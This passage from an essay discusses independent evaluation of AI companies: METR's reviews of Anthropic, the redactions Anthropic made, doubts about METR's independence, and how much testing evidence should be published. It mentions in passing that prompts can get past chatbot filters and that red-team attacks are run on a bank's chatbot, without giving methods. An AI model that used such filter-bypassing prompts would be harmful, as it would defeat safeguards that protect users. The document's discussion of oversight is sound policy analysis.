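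METR thus saw much more in November than in October but could publish a smaller share of what mattered. Heavy cuts are avoidable, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

### Whether METR is independent enough

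Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still falls short of the standard for financial auditors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

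Gyges wrote this in September. In later reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's methods and disputed one of its judgements, which answers part of the argument but not the point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but those regulators can order a bank to act, whereas METR can only publish its criticism.

### How much secrecy an audit needs

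Anthropic says it withholds information because publishing it could help people misuse the models and because some of it is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept for a specific method of attack, since anyone can copy a published prompt that gets past a chatbot's filter. Publishing test questions also lets developers train their models on the answers.

Anthropic's reason for the November cuts was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing such details could add to the risk METR was assessing. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

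Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons. Companies would learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, could join the debate. Readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from choosing a friendly one.

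Cotra accepts that some material has to stay private, and the Hugging Face investigators did not publish their own prompts or code. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case against the US government, puts the accountability argument more strongly, calling criteria known only to a few powerful people "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and warning that secrecy also leads to avoidable mistakes.

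The arguments for secrecy and for publication mostly concern different information. The US government could keep its hacking tasks secret and still publish what abilities it tests, how it scores them and what happens to a model that does badly. An exam board does something similar when it keeps its questions secret until the exam but publishes the syllabus and the pass mark. The case for hiding the government's criteria and scoring rules is much weaker than the case for hiding the tasks, because they would give an attacker little help.

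Anthropic's cuts are harder to judge because the sensitive material was the evidence itself. A second group of experts could see it in confidence and publish whether they agree with METR. The public still could not check the evidence, but a mistake would go unnoticed only if both groups missed it.

The bank could publish how many attacks the tester tried on its chatbot, how many worked, who paid for the test and whether the bank has fixed the faults. It could keep the successful prompts private until it has fixed them. The contract should also let the tester say publicly when the bank has withheld something that affects the conclusion.
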